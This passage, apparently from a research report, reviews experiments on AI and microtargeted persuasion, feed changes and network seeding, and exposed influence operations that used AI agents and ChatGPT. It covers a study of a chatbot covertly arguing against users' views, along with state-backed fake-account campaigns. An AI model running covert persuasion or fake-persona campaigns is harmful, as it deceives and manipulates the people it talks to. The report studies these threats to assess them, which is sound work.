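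In 2017, Matz and colleagues ran an early test with more than 3.5 million people. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* recounts that they predicted Facebook users' personalities, tailored advertisements to them, and recorded differences in what people bought. Purchases are a poor guide to beliefs, and the differences may have little to do with personality. Facebook's advertising system selects who within the chosen audience sees each advertisement, favouring people who seem likely to respond, so two advertisements can reach different kinds of people. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* describes the same problem in a later test on Meta's platforms, where the advertisements apparently did not reach people at random.

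Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide at random who sees what. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues first tested a set of policy advertisements to predict which would work best on whom. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they then randomly assigned over 5,000 people to four groups. One saw targeted advertisements, one saw the advertisement that had done best overall, one saw advertisements picked at random, and one was a control group.

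Targeting by a single trait was about 70% more persuasive than showing everybody the best advertisement. Adding more traits brought no further gain, and David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works". The older practice of sending different messages to broad groups did work, but its advantage varied a lot between the two policies they studied and was smaller in a second experiment with a different kind of campaign.

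A language model can write a new message for each reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each participant and had it write a short message on one of four political issues. Other participants read a generic message or one that GPT-4 had tailored to the wrong traits. The generic message shifted opinion by 6.20 percentage points, the correctly tailored messages by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The effect of the correctly tailored messages did not differ significantly from that of either alternative, and giving GPT-4 more facts had no clear benefit.

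Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed with critics that testing one model with one way of prompting it cannot settle whether personalisation works. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a single generic one. Most of their AI-written messages shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

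More favourable results come from Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*. In four studies, people gave slightly higher ratings to political advertisements that matched their personality. The researchers estimate that better matching would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. However, they count people as persuaded if they rate an advertisement's persuasiveness above the midpoint of a five-point scale. People can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds, so the figure probably overstates the change in belief. The advantage seems hard to remove. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that it persisted despite pop-up warnings.

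The result most often quoted as evidence for personalised AI persuasion comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated a proposition for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent had six facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than when the opponent was a human without them. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human, and human opponents did not benefit from having them.

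The estimate of 81% is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. It is also an increase in odds, which can sound larger than the underlying change of about 0.36 points on a five-point scale. Participants argued for a side the researchers had assigned, and most kinds of debate left them leaning further towards that side. The comparison therefore partly measures how well GPT-4 prevented this shift. Salvi and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the debate and did not test belief in false claims.

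### What makes an AI model persuasive

A much larger experiment gives a more precise estimate of how much personalisation adds to a conversation's persuasive effect. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political positions. The models ranged from small ones that can run on a laptop to GPT-4.5, one of the most advanced models of early 2025. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the ratings given afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

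Some models received personal information, such as the participant's initial opinion, their reasons for it, their age and their party. Others received an instruction to focus on facts and evidence. The researchers also used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a "reward model", which predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model produced at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. The table shows how many points each change added on the 100-point scale.

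| Change | Effect without it | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, with open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |

Giving the models personal information made them about 5% more persuasive, while telling them to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive. No method of personalisation added more than one point. The reward model made open models much more persuasive but commercial ones only slightly more, so extra training does not always help much more than personal data. Developers' own training can matter more, as two versions of GPT-4o of similar size differed by 3.5 points.

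Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per claim, but those claims were also less reliable. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A campaigner who cares only about persuasion could therefore spread more falsehoods without intending to.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether lies persuade better than the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues found that one model was no more persuasive when told to make up information than when told to use facts. But telling it to make up information raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. They also measured opinions on policies, and did not check whether participants believed particular false claims.

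Although personalisation added little, some people were easier to persuade than others. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the estimated effect was 15.9 points on average but 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Part of this difference arises because people who already agree have less room to move. The difference suggests that a campaigner may gain more from knowing who disagrees than from knowing which argument suits each person. This matters for seeding because messages often travel between friends who already share an opinion. An algorithm that maximises reach would count everyone the message reaches, while the causal method of Cao and colleagues could favour seeds whose contacts still have room to move.

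A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion. However, a post that spreads through a network is usually a fixed message, which is less persuasive than a conversation. In the same experiment, a 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, compared with about 9 for a conversation. The 6.1-point figure probably overstates the effect of a post in a feed, because participants were paid to complete the survey, while most users would scroll past the post.

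Changing an attitude also does not guarantee a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which AI models tried to change both. The models raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not those that changed behaviour most. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional canvassers to raise money for charity. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher after talking to the AI. Both effects are large, but they come from direct requests in conversations that people had agreed to have.

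The invented example of the town, in which a fixed share of believers act, is therefore too simple. Some people may act without changing their beliefs, and a message that changes many minds may lead to little action.

### AI persuasion in everyday use

Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their preprint that people may be unwilling to hold long political discussions with an AI outside a survey. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more natural conditions. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it, mostly for whatever they liked. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The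 other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. One open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

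Low exposure explains only part of this tenfold gap. The policy came up in conversation for only 60% of the covert group, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The share of people who heard the chatbot argue for its assigned side was 51 percentage points higher in the covert group than among the other participants. If the covert arguments affected only people who heard them, the effect on those people was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so low exposure accounts for a factor of about two in the gap, and weaker persuasion among those exposed accounts for a factor of about five.

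One reason for the weaker persuasion is that the covert arguments were short. A typical conversation that mentioned the policy had 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many covert arguments as the third with the fewest openings, but their opinions did not clearly move further. The effect may also fade quickly. It was 0.099 among people who had a suitable conversation within a day of the final survey and 0.059 among those who had one within a week, although these groups differ in other ways.

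The result is encouraging but limited to one policy and one cautious instruction. Velez and colleagues did not test false claims, and a company willing to risk detection could have its chatbot argue more forcefully. Some conditions favoured persuasion, since participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week and few had firm opinions on the policy. Even this restrained chatbot had a drawback for its operator, because participants in the covert group rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

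Multiplying a cascade's expected reach by the effect of a paid conversation would greatly exaggerate how much a message spread through a network changes beliefs. Better models do not remove this problem. In a separate paid survey, the two models behind the chatbot, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, shifted opinions on the same policy by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

### Changes to real feeds

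Feed experiments test exposure and belief together: researchers change what people see on a real platform, then ask about their opinions. *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment most relevant to seeding. For three months around the 2020 US election, the researchers removed every reshared post from the Facebook feeds of a random group of consenting users. Because cascades on Facebook consist largely of reshares, this cut those users off from most cascades.

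Removing reshares greatly reduced how much political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources. People also clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news. Yet Guess and colleagues found no detectable effect on their political beliefs or opinions. The researchers did not test belief in particular falsehoods, and they surveyed people while the change was in place, so the experiment does not show what would have happened later.

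However, the experiment could miss some effects of cascades. Participants' friends still saw reshared posts and could tell participants about them. Participants had also used Facebook before the experiment, and three months without reshares may not undo the influence of earlier years.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to one of two feeds for seven weeks in 2023. They saw either the algorithmic feed, which recommends posts, or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt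 towards the other side.

The difference seems to come from whom people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following these accounts after it was turned off. Removing a source of influence can therefore have no visible effect even if introducing it did. The result also gives some support to the concern that a platform can influence opinion by adding links between people. Biondi and colleagues reversed a majority this way in simulation, but the change here was much smaller. Gauthier and colleagues measured attitudes at the end of the seven weeks. The posts that the algorithm promoted were not necessarily false.

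Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' for a week. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100.

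In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues report that people who saw less of the hostile content felt 2.1 points warmer than a control group, while those who saw more of it felt 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could be close to zero. The researchers compare the changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. They measured these effects the day after the experiment ended and do not know how long the effects last. Participants also felt angrier and sadder while scrolling through feeds with more hostile content, but this difference was no longer significant in the final survey.

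The experiment tested hostile posts regardless of whether they were true, so its results may not apply to false claims. They are more relevant to campaigns that aim to increase division. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, such a campaign changes people's opinions, whereas the hostile posts in this experiment changed how people felt about each other. The extension controlled participants' feeds directly and added about 11 hostile posts a day for the group that saw more of them. A campaigner with a few seeds would struggle to show the same person that many.

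All of these experiments could miss larger effects on small groups. According to *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, research on platforms concentrates on average effects and often neglects the people a campaign targets. The paper cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect but affected some groups differently from others. If a false message about polling places kept 5% of one neighbourhood's voters at home, and the neighbourhood had 1% of a city's voters, turnout in the city would fall by only 0.05%, which an experiment on the whole city would be very unlikely to detect.

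### A direct test of seeding and belief

None of these persuasion and feed experiments varied the seeds, the people who receive a message first, so they provide no direct evidence on the harm from better seeding. That would take a trial that varies the seeds and then measures what everybody believes. The larger Honduran trial comes closest, since it varied the seeds and measured knowledge and attitudes, but it tested accurate advice that health workers gave face to face.

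A trial that resembled an online campaign would use many separate communities, such as groups on a messaging service. Researchers would give the same message to seeds chosen at random in some communities, to hubs in others, and to seeds chosen by an influence-maximisation algorithm in a third set, while a fourth set would receive no message. They would record who saw the message and survey people in every community before it spread, soon afterwards and a month later. To avoid misleading anybody, they could use a true but little-known fact, although this would not show whether a false claim spreads or persuades in the same way.

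Such a trial would have to be very large. If better seeds raised the share of people who see the message from 20% to 30%, and seeing it shifted belief by 0.1 standard deviations, the average belief in the two sets of communities would differ by only 0.01 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to survey about 157,000 people for each method of seeding. If people's earlier answers explained 80% of the variation in their later ones, about 31,000 would be enough. Both numbers would rise if people in the same community tended to answer alike, which is likely when they get their news from each other.

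## Observations of real platforms and exposed campaigns

Nobody has yet run such a trial. The alternative is to study past events, using platforms' records of who shared what and exposed covert campaigns. Unlike the village trials, these cases involve real falsehoods and real deceivers. But nobody assigned the seeds at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the spread they caused.

An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to shift what a population believes or does. There is no public evidence that any exposed operation used an influence-maximisation algorithm to choose its seeds. Where something is known about the choice, the operators seem to have picked popular accounts, sympathetic communities or useful institutions by hand.

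### Automated accounts and hubs

Some inauthentic accounts target hubs. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, analysed 14 million tweets that linked to about 400,000 articles in 2016 and 2017. Using software that estimates how likely an account is to be automated, they classed about 6% of the accounts they examined as likely bots. These accounts posted 31% of the tweets that linked to low-credibility sources. They were especially active just after an article appeared, and they tended to mention or reply to people with many followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, all linking to the same false claim that millions of illegal immigrants had voted.

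This is targeting by follower count, which requires no map of the network. Mentioning an account takes almost no effort, so the operator can try hundreds of hubs and has little reason to choose carefully. Most hubs will presumably ignore the link and so never become seeds.

Automated accounts may also occupy central positions themselves. In *Opinion manipulation on Farsi Twitter*, Farzam, Moradi and colleagues (2023) studied over a million tweets from 11 trending discussions in 2019 and 2020. Three were divisive, including one about a ride-sharing driver who refused to serve a woman because of how she wore her hijab. In that discussion, accounts that looked automated tweeted earlier and more often than real users. Across the three divisive discussions, accounts that looked automated were concentrated in the core of the follower network, while those that looked genuine were mostly at its edge.

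That may reflect skilful seeding, but it could also arise because the inauthentic accounts all follow each other, which creates a dense core whether or not anybody else pays attention. Farzam and colleagues also used a measure based on the direction in which posts can travel. By that measure, the automated accounts were well placed to feed posts into the central group of users but were largely absent from the group.

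Software that identifies automated accounts is unreliable for individual accounts, so Farzam and colleagues used it only to compare groups. As a check, they looked at which accounts disappeared soon after a discussion, either because Twitter had suspended them or because their owners had closed them. Among the most retweeted tenth of accounts, the odds of disappearing were 1.94 times as high in divisive discussions as in apolitical ones, compared with only 1.06 times as high among all accounts. This supports the idea that many of the influential accounts were inauthentic, although real Iranians might also close an account after a political argument.

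### The few people who share most false news

Most people share no false news, and a very small number share a great deal. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024), Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg tracked 664,391 Twitter users, matched to voter records, during the 2020 US election. They found that 2,107 users (0.3%) accounted for 80% of the fake news the group shared. These users did not seem to use automation and mostly retweeted by hand.

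This does not necessarily contradict Shao and colleagues, who found automated accounts very active, because the two studies looked at different populations. The 2024 study excluded automated accounts because they have no voter records. Neither study can show whether software or enthusiasts do more to spread false news overall.

These supersharers would be obvious seeds for a false story, and a campaigner could find them without an algorithm by counting the links each account shared. They might not be very good seeds, however. Their posts reached 5.2% of the registered voters on Twitter, which is a large audience for about 2,000 people but far below their 80% share of the fake news. Someone who follows several supersharers may also see the same story repeatedly, but counts only once towards the reach of a seed set.

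Exposure to foreign campaigns can be just as concentrated. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users several times during 2016 for *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They checked which posts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, could have appeared in these users' feeds.

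Eady and colleagues found that 1% of users received 70% of the exposures to posts from the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans were the most exposed, but everybody saw far more posts from American politicians and news outlets than from these accounts. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

The result is evidence against claims that these accounts swung the election by persuading large numbers of Twitter users. It cannot rule out a small effect. It also cannot rule out an effect on the few heavily exposed people, because a sample of this size contains only about 15 of them. The result does not cover the agency's work on Facebook and Instagram, or the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked in the same year.

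### How well researchers can predict large cascades

An algorithm can only choose good seeds if something about a person predicts how far their messages will spread. In *Everyone's an Influencer* (2011), Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues tested this on 74 million cascades that 1.6 million Twitter users started in 2009. A cascade begins when somebody posts a link and grows when followers repost it. The average cascade contained 1.14 people, including the original poster, so most links were never reposted.

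The largest cascades tended to come from people who had many followers and whose earlier links had spread widely. But most people with both advantages started small cascades, and Bakshy and colleagues could not reliably predict which user or link would produce a large one. They recommended seeding many people and relying on their average effect. They also found that, under a wide range of assumptions about cost, seeding many ordinary users would be more cost-effective than seeding a few prominent ones.

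Large cascades are hard to predict, so a campaign can use a good algorithm and still probably fail. Suppose, for illustration, that one random user in 1,000 starts a large cascade, and that one in 100 of the users picked by a good algorithm does. With 50 random seeds, the chance of at least one large cascade is about 5%. With 50 seeds from the algorithm it is 39%, so the campaign still fails about six times in ten. Reaching 39% with random seeds would take about 500 of them, so the algorithm is worth having if each seed is expensive.

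This matters more to a covert campaigner than to an ordinary advertiser. The 63% guarantee applies to the average over many random runs. An advertiser with thousands of promotions gets something close to that average, but a campaigner with one forged document and one election gets only one result, which may differ widely from it.

### Influence and similarity

Bakshy and colleagues credited an account with influence when a follower posted a link after the account had posted it. This overstates influence, because friends resemble each other (homophily) and may post the same link independently.

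Suppose half of a town distrusts vaccines, and people are friends only with those who agree with them. A website that only the distrustful half reads publishes a rumour, and 40% of its readers post it without seeing anyone else's posts, so nobody has influenced anybody. Yet a resident whose friend posted the rumour has a 40% chance of posting it too, compared with 15% for a resident whose friend did not. An analyst who attributed the difference to influence would overestimate the effect of friends by 25 percentage points. Checking who posted first doesn't help much, because some people read the website earlier in the day than others.

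This mistake would carry over to influence-maximisation algorithms. A campaigner who estimated link probabilities from such data would seed people whose friends were going to post the rumour anyway. The reported reach would be large, but nearly all of it would have happened without the campaign. Experiments avoid the problem by randomly choosing who gets the message, as in the Facebook voting study, but only a platform can easily do that on a large scale.

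Tian and Rizoiu (2025), in *Estimating Online Influence Needs Causal Modeling!*, try to infer cause and effect from ordinary records. They use changes in Google search volume for a subject as a sign of attention from outside the platform. Their model estimates how much engagement (likes, shares, comments and emoji) a post would have received if search interest had been different.

1. For each post, collect its engagement over time and the search interest in related phrases, such as "election fraud", at ten-minute intervals.
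2. Train one part of the model to predict when search interest will spike, based on the time, earlier spikes and the post's earlier engagement.
3. Train another part alongside it to predict later engagement from earlier engagement and searches.
4. Change the search record, for instance by making a spike weaker, earlier or longer, and predict the engagement again.

If G is the real search record, G′ the altered one and Y the engagement, the estimated effect is

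Δ = E[Y | G′] − E[Y | G].

The model needs the second step because news coverage can send people to a post, but a popular post can also send people to Google. Predicting searches from earlier engagement can separate the effect of the searches from the popularity that the post already had.

Tian and Rizoiu applied the method to about a million Facebook posts on bushfires, climate change, vaccination and COVID-19, and to 746,653 posts from 41 accounts that experts had linked to coordinated information operations. It predicted engagement 15% to 22% better than existing methods. In case studies of 492 users, its estimates of influence closely matched those of experts.

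Better prediction does not prove a causal effect, however, because nobody can observe the engagement a post would have had in a different week. A politician's speech could raise both searches and shares at once, and the model might then attribute the shares to the searches. Tian and Rizoiu assume that outside attention affects engagement only through steps they can observe, and they accept that nobody can fully verify their assumptions. They also treat coordinated activity as a minor alternative route, which may be reasonable for bushfires but is awkward for studies of influence operations, which focus on coordinated activity.

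The method also works with each post's total engagement, so it cannot show whether one friend influenced another or the two are just similar. A campaigner could perhaps use it to decide when to post or which accounts to try to win over, but would still lack the link probabilities that influence maximisation requires.

### Campaigns run by AI agents

Records of exposed campaigns are more direct evidence of how deceivers choose their targets. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), published in The New York Times in September 2026, describes the most automated campaigns exposed so far. US officials and security researchers told the newspaper that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents, programs that can operate software by themselves, built on freely available Chinese models. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts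 on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics.

The Jerusalem Post (2026), in *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, reports that one of the Israeli groups, the Tel Aviv company IntelEye, bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to AI agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on other people's posts to boost engagement. According to the investigation, they published content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to manipulate discussion of the coming Israeli elections. The company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the work was defensive research and the agents had not been very successful.

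These details describe how the accounts and posts were produced, and they give no sign of a method for choosing whom to reach. Frenkel and colleagues call the campaigns crude. IntelEye's main obstacle seems to have been keeping accounts active, since nine out of ten were useless. Lou and colleagues simulated the same number of working accounts, a thousand, but in a network of only 10,000 people. On a platform with hundreds of millions of users, a thousand accounts that mostly post comments would fall far short of the infiltration that caused the damage in that simulation.

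An agent that reads replies and tracks what works could in principle learn which users to approach without a map of the network, but nobody has shown that these agents did so.

### False fronts

Since 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has been exposing influence operations that use its products. In October 2026 it described a Russian and an Iranian operation in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Both relied on outsiders to spread their material and seem to have chosen them because of their jobs.

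The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that roughly a dozen small and midsize outlets published nearly 100 of these articles, and that one of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The operation also posted batches of comments on social media, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

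An editor at such an outlet is a seed with an existing audience. Finding one takes a list of websites that cover the Middle East and accept freelance work. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the articles appeared in the Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site. Anyone can post in that section without review, so the operation did not need to convince an editor there.

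The Russian operation, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, worked in Latin America. In its most successful episode, the operators claimed they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured the nationalist leader Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera because his movement killed Polish civilians during the Second World War. At least one school held such an event. Peruvian and Polish media covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for Bandera's professed supporters.

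In influence-maximisation terms, the schools were the seeds, and the cascade ran through journalists in two countries to a politician. But no spreading model would have picked these schools from a map of social contacts. They were useful because they would obey an email from an education authority and because the resulting story would anger people in Poland. To foresee that anger, the operators needed to understand a historical grievance.

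The same operators secretly controlled a research organisation, the Social Research Center. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that it published more than 60 articles, many containing original research. The researchers who produced them received salaries and did not know they were working for Russians. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling this the most complex front it had disrupted.

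OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a similar Russian operation that took less effort, the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. Of 36 articles sampled from its website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. To find readers, its operators replied to real users' posts on the newsletter platform Substack and asked those users to follow the institute. The posts covered a wide range of topics, which suggests that the operators were not very selective.

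### Profiles and influencers

GoLaxy, a private Chinese company, is the case closest to algorithmic targeting. In August 2025, two Vanderbilt University professors published an essay about leaked internal documents linked to the company, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing’s Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025). Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy seemed to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

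Two of the Vanderbilt researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, discussed the documents in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2025). According to Lawfare's summary, the documents reveal a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles of people and generates durable fake personas.

Profiles of this kind help an operator microtarget, by deciding what to tell each person and which persona should say it. Microtargeting added little to persuasion in the large experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. Choosing seeds is a separate task, which requires knowing who passes messages to whom. A company that collects millions of posts a day could try to infer this from reposts and replies, although it would have to account for similarity between friends. The summary doesn't mention any attempt to do this. Internal documents may also describe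 what a company hopes to build or sell, so they are better evidence of GoLaxy's ambitions than of its results.

Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, is the best-known earlier case. It obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and promised clients advertisements matched to people's personalities. This was also microtargeting, and there is no good evidence that it changed the result of an election.

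Some operations choose people to spread a message, apparently by hand. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented personas, some posing as Chinese immigrants, to encourage one influencer who was already criticising the United States. The operators also had ChatGPT extract usernames and format data for worksheets, which seems closer to clerical work than to network analysis.

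Storm-1516, a Russian operation that fabricates stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, uses influencers more systematically. Darren Linvill, co-director of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, explains the method in an interview in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). The operators invent a story and place it online. Influencers then introduce it to communities that want to believe it, and members of those communities repeat it without knowing where it came from. Linvill compares this to how marketing companies use influencers.

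### Whether anyone has used formal seed optimisation

None of the operations described here is known to have used formal seed optimisation. Picking popular accounts by hand does not count, because the operator approaches whoever seems promising based on follower counts and subject matter, without modelling how the message will spread.

The two methods can produce different seeds when popular accounts share an audience, as in the eight-person network. An operator with long experience of a community may notice such overlaps without mathematics, and may prefer them if a story needs repetition to catch on.

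*Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia et al., 2025) says that it has become fairly easy to identify people who are susceptible to manipulation by analysing their online behaviour. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that AI tools can help foreign actors "identify audiences to target". Both statements concern the people a campaign wants to reach, and neither shows that anyone has optimised the choice of people who first spread the message.

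It would be hard for an outsider to tell whether a campaign had used an influence-maximisation algorithm to choose its targets, because the messages look the same whether software or an analyst chose who receives them. An investigator with a map of the network could check whether the targets' audiences overlapped less than those of equally popular accounts, but they could also overlap less because the operator wanted one influencer in each country. Convincing proof would probably have to come from the operators' own files or software.

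Operators might also choose not to use influence-maximisation algorithms, for good reasons. The data are hard to get, large cascades are difficult to predict, and the gain over seeding the hubs can be modest. An operator whose posts get almost no views has more urgent problems than optimising seeds, and placing one article with an established outlet may increase reach more than any rearrangement of seeds among fake accounts.

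### What the campaigns achieved

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign has spread. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), a campaign rated 1 stays within a single community or platform, while one rated 6 triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence. The ratings below come from that article, two of OpenAI's own reports, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

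| Operation | Main way of reaching people | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Five operations exposed in May 2024 | Social media posts and comments | 2 at most |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Posts on X | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | Fake accounts promoting a website | Low 3 |
| Iranian operation, comments | Social media comments | 2 |
| Iranian operation, articles | Editors of small and midsize outlets | 4 |
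| Dark Clark | Schools, news media and unwitting staff | 5 |

OpenAI looked for signs that real accounts with large audiences had amplified the "Tech and Tariffs" operation's false claims about ChatGPT user data, and found none. After 30 such investigations, the company concluded that operations which place stories in real media tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts. This pattern partly reflects the rating scale, which scores stories higher when news outlets or public figures pick them up. The low engagement with fake accounts' posts is evidence that depends less on the scale. According to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, an earlier OpenAI report on a Russian network called Rybar also found that impact depended heavily on the accounts' existing reach and on coordination.

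A high rating does not mean that many people changed their minds. Dark Clark used a forged email, and according to NPR it earned its rating because a political figure responded in public. Nobody measured whether Poles thought worse of Ukraine afterwards. The operators' reports are little help, because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

The study of Storm-1516 measured spread more precisely. Linvill, Patrick Warren and their colleagues followed 11 false stories that Zelensky or his wife had bought luxuries, including a yacht and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Before each story appeared, almost nobody on X mentioned Zelensky and, for example, Cartier in the same post, so the researchers could track the story by counting posts about him that contained its keyword. In the week after a story's release, these posts made up about 8% of all posts about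 Zelensky on average.

This design deals with the problem of similarity between friends. Two people who distrust Zelensky might criticise him independently, but they would not independently invent the same jewellery purchase, so nearly all the talk about it must trace back to the campaign. It is less clear how much the campaign added to criticism of Zelensky, since people who posted about the yacht might otherwise have shared a different complaint about him.

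The 8% also applies only to a story's first week. The 11 stories appeared over about a year and a half (78 weeks). If posts about Zelensky were equally common every week and each story disappeared after its first week, the stories together made up about 1% of the posts about him in that period. The count includes posts that mocked or debunked the stories. The study did not compare different sets of influencers, so it does not estimate how much the choice of seeds mattered.

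In the interview that Jackson and Hendrix published, Linvill argues that these operations aim to change what people talk about more than what they believe. A politician who sees a subject everywhere may conclude that voters care about it. For a campaign with this aim, reach would be close to the goal itself, so better seeding would be more valuable than the persuasion experiments suggest. The Polish response to the school event is one example, but nobody has yet shown how often politicians react this way.

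DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, distinguishes between generative AI's ability to increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns and the campaigns' effect on public opinion, which remains an open question. DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists used the AI model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. This shows a good deal about their intentions and working habits, but nothing about their audience. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, likewise found that AI had increased the speed and scale of campaign production.

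### The campaigns nobody has exposed

Exposed campaigns may be unrepresentative, because clumsy operators are easier to catch. Suppose 80 of 100 campaigns are clumsy and 20 are skilful. If investigators expose half of the clumsy ones and one in 20 of the skilful ones, they will report 40 clumsy campaigns and one skilful one. Skilful campaigns would then make up about 2% of reported cases, when their true share is 20%. If only skilful operators optimised their choice of seed accounts, the lack of a documented case would be unsurprising.

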